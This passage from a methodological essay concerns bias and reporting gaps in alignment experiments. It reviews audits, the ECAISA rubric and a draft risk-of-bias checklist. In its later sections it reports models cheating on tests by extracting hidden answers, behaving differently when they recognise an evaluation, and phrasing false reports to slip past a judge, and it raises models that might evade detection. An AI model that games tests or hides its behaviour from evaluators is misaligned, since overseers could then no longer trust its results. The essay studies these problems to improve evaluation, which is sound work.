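| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities | Partly, through advice on comparing models |
| Network best practice | Automated tests, mainly of capabilities | Partly, through the rule on using the same grader |
| ISED advice | Evaluations in general | Not specifically |

An alignment team could use these documents to describe its test fairly well, but they cover little of the experiment around the test, such as whether the comparison model had the same amount of extra training, how many times the team trained each model, or how it chose the final version. Unlike them, Keivan Navaie's ECAISA, a rubric from July 2026, was written for alignment papers.

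Advice about single scores can also mislead a team comparing two models. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and ISED warns that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. The warning is fair here, but overlapping intervals are a poor test when both models have done the same tasks.

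Suppose the comparison model answers honestly on 332 of 400 tasks and the trained model on 348, again 83% and 87%. The separate intervals overlap, running from about 79% to 87% and from about 84% to 90%. But suppose the trained model was honest on every task where the comparison model was, and on 16 more. If either model were equally likely to be the honest one on each of those 16 tasks, the trained model would be honest on all 16 only about once in 65,000 tries. A team that looked only at the intervals would dismiss a difference that luck on individual tasks can hardly explain. The team would still need more training runs to find out whether the method reliably produces this difference.

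### What happened when conferences introduced checklists

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, some of which introduced checklists several years ago. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist, a policy encouraging authors to share code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reported that about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. But the conference introduced all three measures together and had no control group, and the code policy seems a more likely cause of this large increase than the checklist.

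Natural language processing conferences introduced their own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists and found signs that authors reported more details, such as training settings and how much computing they used, after the checklist was introduced. Even so, authors said they shared their code for only 46% of submissions.

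Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, perhaps because careful authors write better papers or because the answers impressed reviewers. Either way, an author who knows about this pattern has a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases. The medical experiments show that completed checklists can be unreliable, because the manuscripts at *BMJ Open* all arrived with them and still lacked much of the required information.

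### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies show large gaps in how developers and evaluators report their tests. Staufer and colleagues used their audit-card template to score 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025. They scored each element 0 (not reported), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive).

| Element | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
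| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection and payment of evaluators) | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. On integrity, 17 of the 20 reports contained nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and the other three contained very little. Reports from the same company could differ widely, and the averages for four Google DeepMind reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. These scores measure only disclosure, so a report whose writers explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for review.

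The largest survey, by Reuel and colleagues, has a database of 101,955 results (the abstract gives 101,843) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Usually this was the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or the limit on answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

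Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for every benchmark, whatever its size.

Benchmark documentation looks even worse. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the required information, or about three of 28 fields, and none had a link to a preregistered plan. These gaps probably result in part from how Reuel and colleagues collected the data, though they attribute them to public reporting itself. Much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. For the other 424, many fields may be blank even though the original paper contains the answer.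 The 10.7% is therefore a better measure of what a reader can find in one place than of what benchmark designers have published.

These surveys show how much is missing, but they did not test whether a checklist would help. Reuel and colleagues doubt that another form would help, because filling one in duplicates work and evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. They instead collect the information automatically and show readers what is missing. The people they interviewed generally liked the result, and one thought it would save a great deal of time. But they conducted only 12 interviews, and a systematic study of how people use the cards is still to come.

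Automatic collection can save authors from copying details such as temperature settings into another form, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as whether the person who designed an alignment method had seen the test. Someone has to ask the team, preferably while an editor or conference can still withhold acceptance.

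## What happened when alignment papers were scored against a rubric?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) presents two small studies of published work, a rubric for scoring papers, and the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), which covers both the test of an alignment claim and the research behind it. Navaie argues that alignment researchers need stricter norms than other AI researchers because they have to show that something will not happen. Most developers would be pleased with a model that behaves well on 99.9% of tasks, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1%.

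### Eight principles

A coder gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles. A 0 means no real evidence of the practice, a 1 means partial evidence, and a 2 means the paper meets a written threshold. Coders may use only the paper, its appendices and material the authors link to, and they give the lower score when in doubt.

| Principle | What earns a 2, in short |
|---|---|
| P1 Transparency | Enough code, data and test material for others to scrutinise the work, or a documented plan for whatever the authors withhold |
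| P2 Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, all funding and privileged access, and a public way to correct errors |
| P3 Proportionate claims | Clear measures and baselines, enough experimental detail, and at least one check of robustness |
| P4 Independent verification | Replication or a structured attack by outsiders, or a package that helps outsiders attempt one |
| P5 Artefact stewardship | Versioned files with a permanent identifier, a licence and a named maintainer |
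| P6 Red-teaming | A systematic attempt to make the model misbehave, with successes and failures reported |
| P7 Uncertainty accounting | A structured list of assumptions and unknowns, a statement of the remaining risk, and sensitivity analyses |
| P8 Decision relevance | What the result does and does not imply, and guidance for people who might rely on it |

Some thresholds are looser than the principles they belong to. In the rubric's summary, a package for outside verification needs both a clear protocol and evidence that outsiders have used it to earn a 2 on P4. In the full codebook, either is enough, so a team could get the top score for independent verification before anyone had verified its work. The code requires authors to preregister their analysis plans, but the codebook awards a 2 on P3 without a preregistered plan. On P2, it accepts a reason given afterwards for the choice of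 measures, which an author can nearly always find.

### How much a claim requires, and what authors may withhold

Authors have more to do if more depends on their claim. Navaie defines four tiers:

| Tier | Type of claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Exploratory ideas | Label conjectures, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Findings used to steer research | An analysis plan, full reporting and a replication package |
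| T2 | Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Outside replication or attack, a red-team report and an uncertainty audit |
| T3 | Claims used to justify deployment or policy | All eight principles |

The claim about the chat model that falsely reports success would belong in T2 if false reports count as deceptive failures, and in T1 otherwise. The team would need outsiders to repeat or attack its work only if the claim were in T2. Navaie does not specify who chooses the tier, and a team that chooses its own has a reason to choose T1.

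Authors need not publish material that is dangerous or commercially confidential. A "disclosure ladder" gives them four options: publish everything (L0), publish with redactions (L1), share sensitive material with vetted outsiders (L2), or announce the restriction now and release the material later (L3).

A committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert decides on each restriction. The members record who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies, and when they will reconsider, and they sign a public log entry. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee that reviews the challenge must be new. Even so, the lead researcher helps decide what critics of the study may see.

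### Seven measures against gaming

Navaie expects some authors to satisfy the form of the code without the substance, and proposes seven countermeasures:

- Venues and funders check a random sample of papers against the files their authors promised.
- A lottery selects some T2 and T3 claims for outsiders to reproduce or attack.
- Authors publish digital fingerprints of their files, which would expose later changes.
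- Authors keep a public page where anyone can report errors.
- Committees log every decision to withhold material.
- Red-team reports include the threat, the limits on the attackers, the criteria for success and a public summary.
- Authors disclose any access that outsiders lack, for example to an unreleased model.

The random checks and the lottery look most useful, since the medical experiments found little benefit from checklists that nobody compared with the paper. Even infrequent checks could deter a team that publishes often. If a conference audits 5% of its papers, a lab with ten hollow papers has a 40% chance of having at least one audited.

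The lottery draws only from T2 and T3, so a lab that labels its claim T1 stays out of it. Yet Navaie presents the lottery as a way to stop labs from avoiding verification by placing their strongest claims in a lower tier. Navaie has not tested any of the seven measures.

### Eight papers

For the first study, Navaie chose eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 to cover a range of alignment research. Four, including OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, concern preference learning, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Two cover red-teaming and safety evaluation, one mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), and one robustness to inputs designed to fool a model. The table gives the average scores.

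| Group | Papers | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red-teaming and evaluation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Navaie writes that independent verification (P4) scored "near zero across all groups audited", but the group averages in the table are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. The average across all eight papers is 0.63, the same as for transparency.

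The codebook probably explains this, because it gives a 1 on P4 for strong *internal* verification with no independent replication or outside attack. The papers on interpretability and robustness therefore got half marks for independent verification without having had any. The preference-learning average most likely comes from three 1s and one 0, though one 2, one 1 and two 0s would give the same figure. Navaie may well be right that there were almost no outside checks, but the P4 scores don't show it, because authors can earn a point for checking their own work.

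The zeros on P2 are also puzzling. This principle has separate criteria for selective reporting, conflicts of interest and the correction of errors, but Navaie gives no rule for combining them. A paper needs basic disclosure of interests to score 1 on P8, and the same disclosure should earn a 1 on the conflicts-of-interest part of P2. Yet the interpretability and robustness papers score 1 on P8 and 0 on P2. Perhaps the lowest part determined the score, in which case a paper that reports its failures well could still get a 0 because it lacks an error-correction page.

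Navaie takes the differences in scores between principles as a sign that the rubric detects real differences in practice. But a reader deciding which paper to believe needs a rubric that distinguishes between papers, and on four of the eight principles every group has the same average score.

### Agreement between the two coders

One person did most of the scoring. A second coder scored three of the papers on eight principles and agreed with the first on 20 of the 24 scores (83%). The weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 four times as heavily as one between 0 and 1, was 0.79.

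That figure and the much lower 0.16 that Minozzi's raters achieved with RoB 2 measure different things. Minozzi and colleagues calculated kappa for one judgement across 70 trials, so the raters had to tell trials apart to get a high kappa. Navaie pooled all eight principles, so two coders who gave every paper a 0 on P2, a 1 on P3, and so on would get a kappa of 1 without noticing any difference between papers.

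A pooled figure can also hide items on which coders disagree. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and published agreement for each item, using a variant of kappa. Agreement ranged from 0.22, for a yes-or-no item on comparing results, to 0.95. With three papers, Navaie could not have produced a useful figure for each principle.

The 83% is also imprecise because the sample is so small. If the 24 cells were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 93%, and it should be wider because each paper's eight scores are related. Navaie describes the audit as a demonstration that the rubric is usable, and discloses that the coding was done in-house.

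### Ten papers and five markers

The second study is a pilot for a larger, preregistered survey. Navaie alone coded ten papers for the presence or absence of five practices.

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| Explicit discussion of residual risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
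| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. Navaie concludes that citing such checks cannot be common in alignment research. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would include none of those papers about 6% of the time, so the conclusion holds only if "common" means more than about a quarter. It also holds only if the ten papers were a random sample. The registered protocol specifies random sampling for the full survey, but Navaie does not explain how these ten were chosen.

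A more basic limitation of the marker is that other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite the replication. Even if outsiders repeated every alignment experiment within a year, most of the original papers would still get a 0. The pilot therefore shows how often authors obtain an outside check before they publish, but not how many alignment results have survived one.

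The 40% figure for worst-case results mostly reflects which papers were chosen. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness included such results, and none of the six on preference learning and interpretability did. If eight of the ten papers had been on red-teaming, the figure could have been 80%.

Nine of the ten pilot papers discussed residual risk or limitations in more than boilerplate terms, but all eight papers in the audit scored 0 on uncertainty accounting (P7). Navaie attributes the difference to authors discussing limitations in prose without producing the structured lists that P7 requires. But the codebook gives an unstructured discussion a 1 and requires a structured list only for a 2. Either the audited papers discussed uncertainty less well than the pilot papers, or the coders were stricter than the codebook.

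### How a biased result could get full marks

Most of the rubric's marks are for openness and documentation. P1, P2 and P5 mainly cover what authors release and disclose, while P7 and P8 cover what they write about uncertainty and use. P3, P4 and P6 are closer to how the experiment was conducted, but a team could satisfy all eight items and still publish a biased result.

In the chat-model example, suppose the judge marked 30 of the trained model's false reports as honest because they contained its stock phrase. The trained model would then have made 80 false reports rather than 50, and the method would have lowered the rate by 14 percentage points instead of 20.

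The team could publish its code, tasks and failures, disclose its funding, open an errata page, and give every file a permanent identifier. It could also add a second set of tasks as a robustness check, commission a red-team report, and publish a careful list of uncertainties that omits the stock phrase because nobody had noticed it. If an outside group reran the released package with the same judge, it would get 20 points again, and the paper would score 2 for independent verification.

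No threshold covers whether the judge could identify the models, whether the method's designer had seen the test, or how many times the team trained each model. P3 requires baselines that fit the claim, but a coder could accept the untouched starting model as a fitting baseline. A team could hide which model wrote each answer, have someone else write the test, and train five models of each kind, and still score mostly 0s and 1s because it released no code and had no outside check.

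Openness still helps here, because a hostile outsider with access to all 1,000 answers might spot the phrase. Navaie says the aim is to make claims auditable, not to certify them, and acknowledges that the practices being scored "may track but do not equal research quality". By that description, ECAISA is closer to CONSORT than to RoB 2, though it adds some requirements for outside testing.

ECAISA coders also score a whole paper, whereas RoB 2 assesses each result separately. If the chat-model team also reported a machine count of how many of its programs ran without errors, the stock phrase would not affect that count, but an ECAISA coder would give both results the same eight scores. Navaie avoids the problem with summed quality scales by not adding the scores together, but suggests a badge for papers that follow "all or most" of the principles. A paper with no outside verification might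 then earn the badge on its other strengths.

### What Navaie still plans to test

Navaie lists biased sampling, subjective coding and doubts about what the rubric measures as threats to the audit's validity, and plans to validate the rubric in four stages:

1. Two or three more coders, from different disciplines, score the same eight papers.
2. Two independent coders score a random sample of at least 30 papers, stratified by type of research, under a preregistered plan.
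3. Researchers match papers that follow ECAISA's practices with papers that don't, and compare how often their results replicate and how often someone corrects their errors.
4. A venue, funder or lab adopts the code for one group of projects and compares the outcomes with a control group.

Navaie regards the code as unvalidated until the last two stages are complete. The third stage matters most to a reader, because higher scores might be unrelated to whether a result holds up. The preregistered survey that began with the pilot will also cover at least 30 papers, with a second coder from outside the project. The survey does not seem to have come out yet, and nobody appears to have published a reply to Navaie or applied the rubric independently.

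### Other audits

Most related audits examine benchmarks rather than experiments on alignment methods. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Ren and colleagues' 2024 audit, *Safetywashing*, compared claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them across a range of benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that 66% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed did not explicitly specify which risks they covered.

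The audit most like Navaie's is *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), in which two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks from 0 to 2 and reached a kappa of 0.87. Its rubric comes from human-computer interaction research, and the paper acknowledges that a rubric from another tradition would produce a different audit. ECAISA's results also depend on the traditions behind it. It draws heavily on open science and safety engineering, so its coders look for permanent identifiers and uncertainty registers, which alignment papers lack.

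Two audits of other AI papers used methods that Navaie could borrow. *The novelty exposed* (2026) sampled 40 of 64 eligible language-model reports at random, following a protocol written before any reports were read. Two AI models from different companies coded the reports, and a script checked that every supporting quotation appeared in the report, but no human has checked the results yet. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers that use a language model as judge. A person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated answers and agreed with them 88% of the time (kappa 0.73). Of 227 papers that compared systems using such a judge, only 64% named the judge and gave the number of test items. About one in six of the 30 hand-coded papers had repeated the evaluation.

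Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise alignment research without scoring it. They compare studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to apes too readily, and lacked a strong theory. Publishing more data would not correct any of these faults; for example, a team could release every transcript and still base its case on the two most striking ones.

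Nobody seems to have checked papers on alignment methods against a list of common pitfalls, as Arp and colleagues did in computer security. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), they read 30 security papers from leading conferences and recorded which of ten pitfalls each one contained. They found sampling bias in 90% of the papers and an inappropriate threat model in 60%, and most of the papers tested their methods only in the laboratory.

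## What would a risk-of-bias tool for alignment methods ask?

Arp and colleagues could check security papers for pitfalls because they had a list of ten. Alignment researchers seem to have no such list. The six domains below are an untested, illustrative draft of what a risk-of-bias tool for alignment methods might contain. Five are adapted from RoB 2. The sixth, leakage, covers cases where a team develops a method using the same test on which it later reports results. Drug trials don't need this domain because a drug cannot be trained to produce better blood-pressure readings.

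The evidence for the domains is uneven. Researchers have directly measured the errors of model judges, but the case for asking about seeds, tuning effort and selective reporting rests more on arithmetic and on findings from neighbouring fields.

### The nearest existing tool

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a tool for appraising prediction models in healthcare, such as a program that estimates a patient's chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years. The update covers machine learning as well as older statistical methods. It has 34 signalling questions in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

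Most of these questions concern patients and their data, and the tool assesses how well one model predicts, whereas a claim about an alignment method concerns the difference between two models. But some of its principles carry over. Moons and colleagues separate the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in measuring its performance, since an accuracy figure can be trustworthy or misleading however well the model was built. The draft likewise covers only the measured difference between two models, so a method's ingenuity does not affect the assessment.

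Moons and colleagues also word every question so that "yes" is the reassuring answer, and the draft does the same. As with RoB 2, an appraiser would assess one result at a time. The running example is again the team that penalised a chat model for false reports of success, and reported that the rate of such reports fell from 30% to 10% on 500 unsolvable programming tasks.

### Comparison

- 1.1: Did both models start from the same model and get the same amount of further training?
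- 1.2: Did the team put as much effort into tuning the comparison model as into tuning the method?
- 1.3: Did the team train several models of each kind with different seeds, and base its confidence interval on the differences between them?

Question 1.1 rules out the untouched starting model as a comparison. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show why in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They studied Olmo3, a family of models with public copies from several stages of training. They gave each copy 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, collected three answers per prompt, and had another model score whether the answers showed any recognition of being tested.

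In the smaller Olmo3 model, 0.5% of answers showed signs of this before supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and 3.7% did afterwards. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. But a team that fine-tuned a model with its method and compared it with the unmodified base model could mistake a change like this for an effect of the method.

Unequal tuning usually makes the method look better than it is. Suppose the penalty does nothing, and models' false-report rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The team tries ten settings of the penalty and keeps the best model, but trains the comparison model only once. On average, the best model's false-report rate will be 1.54 standard deviations lower than the comparison model's, so the penalty will appear to reduce the rate by 4.6 points.

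To expose this error, the team would have to train another model with the same setting and a new seed. Testing the chosen model on new tasks would not reveal it, because that model really does make fewer false reports than most. The team could also avoid the problem by training ten comparison models and keeping the best one.

Question 1.3 matters because the usual confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. Suppose the team trains three models with the penalty and three without it. The models trained with the penalty make false reports on 6%, 10% and 20% of tasks, and the others do so on 22%, 30% and 38%. The average difference is 18 points, and an interval based on the variation between the models runs from about 1 to 35 points. With one model of each kind and 500 tasks, the team would have reported an interval of about 5 points either side of its result, which is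 far too narrow for a claim about the method.

Training only one model of each kind makes the result imprecise rather than biased, since the team is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. Moons and colleagues warn against confusing the two. The question still belongs in the tool because readers normally rely on the interval to judge imprecision, and an interval that leaves out the largest source of chance error makes the result look more certain than it is.

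### Departures from the stated method

- 2.1: Was the stated method the only planned difference between the two models?
- 2.2: Did the team test both models with the same prompts, tools, filters and settings?
- 2.3: Did the models and the judge stay at the same version throughout?

Teams often improve several things at once. Suppose the chat-model team introduced the penalty together with a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. The new prompt tells the model to admit when a task is impossible. To find out how much the penalty contributed, the team would have to test all four combinations:

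| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30% | 14% |
| Penalty | 24% | 10% |

In this invented case, the penalty lowers the false-report rate by 6 points with the old prompt and 4 with the new one. Most of the improvement comes from the new prompt. If the team compared only the old prompt without the penalty to the new prompt with it, it would credit the penalty with the full 20-point drop.

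Small differences in a system prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a particular marker when it takes a prompt for a test. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt stating that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared in every dataset. A line stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time. This model was unusually sensitive to such cues, so an ordinary model may respond less, but an appraiser should still want to see both system prompts in full.

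Bundled changes tend to favour the method, since teams add changes they expect to help. Whether a change counts as a departure depends on the claim, much as RoB 2's questions depend on the effect of interest. The answer to 2.1 is yes if the team claims only that the penalty and the new prompt *together* reduce false reports, and no if the paper's title credits the penalty alone.

Changes to the judge's version are easier to overlook. If the team scored the comparison model in March and the trained model in June, but the supplier updated the judge in May, the two scores come from different judges.

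### Missing runs and outputs

- 3.1: Does the result include every training run the team started?
- 3.2: Does it include all or nearly all of each model's outputs?
- 3.3: If not, does the conclusion hold under other reasonable ways of counting the missing ones?

A training run may produce a model that writes gibberish. The team may reasonably decide not to test such a model, but if the penalty ruins one run in three and ordinary training ruins none, testing only the remaining models makes the penalty look better than it is. Outputs can also be missing because a model returns nothing, runs out of space before it finishes, or answers in a format that the scoring program can't read.

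How evaluators count awkward outputs can determine the result. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
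|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them a robust measurement. METR was measuring one model's capabilities rather than the effect of an alignment method, but alignment teams have to make the same choice whenever a model cheats on one of their tests.

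Refusals often complicate comparisons in alignment work. Suppose the comparison model attempts all 500 tasks and makes 150 false reports, while the trained model refuses 200 tasks and makes 90 false reports on the other 300. False reports have fallen from 30% to 18% of all tasks, but they are still 30% of attempted tasks, so the trained model is no more honest when it attempts a task. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs both, along with the number of refusals.

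Excluding outputs can be justified. Heidari and colleagues altered several models' internal activity to see how their answers changed, and one model returned empty responses when the alteration was too strong. They left these cases out of the averages but marked them on the charts, so readers can see that the averages cover only the conditions in which the model still worked.

### Measurement of the behaviour

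- 4.1: Did the judge score an answer the same way whichever model wrote it?
- 4.2: Did the team keep the judge, and close relatives of it, out of training?
- 4.3: Did the models behave as they would have done outside a test?

#### Unequal errors

A table like Lang and Stroup's would show whether the judge knew which model wrote each answer. Even with the names hidden, a judge may be less accurate on one model's style of writing.

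Suppose the method has no effect, and both models break a rule in 20% of their answers. The judge never flags an answer that follows the rule. It catches 90% of the comparison model's violations but only 60% of the trained model's, perhaps because the trained model has learned to phrase them more politely. The measured violation rate is then 18% for the comparison model and 12% for the trained one, and the team wrongly announces that its method cut violations by a third. More data would not correct this error, just as it would not correct the nurse's skewed readings.

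In general, if sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge catches and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled. In the example, specificity is 1, so the team divides 18% by 0.9 and 12% by 0.6 and gets 20% both times, which means the corrected rates show no reduction.

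The correction can make the error worse if the team uses the same figures for both models. If it mixes the two models' answers in one labelled sample and finds an average sensitivity of 75%, the corrected rates are 24% and 16%, and the false difference grows from 6 points to 8. The team has to check the judge separately on each model. A person who read 500 answers from each would find about 100 violations in each set, enough to show that the judge caught about 90 of one model's violations and 60 of the other's.

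A real comparison went wrong in this way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen on biology questions, in percentage points, according to each of two judges.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
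| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate corrections, by a more stable method | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges scored Gemma, the better model, well below Qwen, and the shared correction increased the error. The separate corrections put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold. Both judges were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and on Gemma's they did little better than guess. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

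Biology was the worst case. In mathematics, the judges were more accurate and the two models were nearly equal, but Gemma's raw score was still about 4 points lower, with intervals that excluded zero. Exam answers are also easier to check than most of the behaviour alignment researchers study, so judge error may be a bigger problem in their work.

A safety judge's error rates can change with the style of the answers alone. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite them in different styles. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But when the answers were rewritten to read like stories, one widely used judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%.

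If 20% of a model's answers are harmful, the formula above gives a reported rate of 35% for the original style and 24% for the story style. A method that only made the model write in the story style would therefore appear to cut harmful answers by almost a third. These percentages are rough because they come from 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. With another judge in the study, which was stricter with stories than with the original style, the same method would have appeared to increase harmful answers.

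#### A judge with a part in training

The chat-model team needs a way to detect false reports during training so that it can penalise them. It may be tempted to use the same judge for training and testing. Suppose that judge recognises 120 of the comparison model's 150 false reports. Training could teach the model to stop making those 120, or to phrase them like the 30 that the judge misses. In either case, the judge would detect no false reports, and the training would look completely successful.

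A judge can also favour a model trained on the output of a related model. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had three large models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3) each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained smaller "student" models on the answers. The large models then judged pairs of students.

Li and colleagues measured how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate across both teachers. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is, its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that average. They averaged this excess over the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the result was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and LLaMA, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%).

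A connection between the judge and the training data doesn't always produce bias, but readers can't easily tell when it will. The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model. It normally makes the trained model look better than it is, and the simplest remedy is to use a judge from an unrelated family and check it against human labels.

#### A model that recognises the test

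Question 4.3 will often be the hardest to answer. A team might search its transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal activity of six models with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one pattern. The probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would contain one.

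The probe may have succeeded by detecting subject or wording rather than purpose, since honesty tests and everyday chats differ in all three. The study supports the claim that transcripts are a poor guide to what a model represents internally more strongly than the claim that all six models knew they were being tested.

A model's behaviour can also depend on what kind of test it takes the prompt to be. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sorted the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, by whether it treated a request as a test of the model's abilities or of its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of abilities. To check whether this interpretation affected behaviour, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, and 10 of 11 openings shifted compliance in the expected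 direction.

Training that makes a model more likely to suspect a safety test could produce an apparent effect without changing how the model treats ordinary requests. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests 30 percentage points less often when it suspects a test. The comparison model suspects one in half of its conversations, and the trained model in 90%. The trained model's compliance on the test would then be 12 points lower (0.4 × 30), even though both models behave the same way when they are equally suspicious.

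A team can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects the result by repeating the test with cues that make it seem more or less like an evaluation, and comparing the method's effect each time. If a 20-point fall in false reports shrinks to 5 points when the tasks come from real users' requests, awareness is a likely reason, though the tasks may also differ in other ways.

Good results are harder to interpret if models might be hiding their behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would be more worried about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An appraiser who takes this concern seriously could seldom answer "yes" to question 4.3, and would need evidence from outside the test to answer "probably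 yes".

### Selection of the reported result

- 5.1: Did the team choose its benchmarks, prompts and main measure before it saw any results?
- 5.2: Did it report the results for every seed, checkpoint, prompt and benchmark it tried?

Choosing among prompts, benchmarks and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) raises the same problem as choosing among pain scales and time points in a drug trial.

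If a method has no effect and the team tests it on five benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, provided the tests are independent. In a standard two-sided test, half of the false positives would count against the method, so the chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. Readers can correct for the number of tests by requiring significance at the 1% level, which lowers the 23% to 4.9%. They can't do this if the paper reports only the successful benchmark, because they don't know how many tests the team ran.

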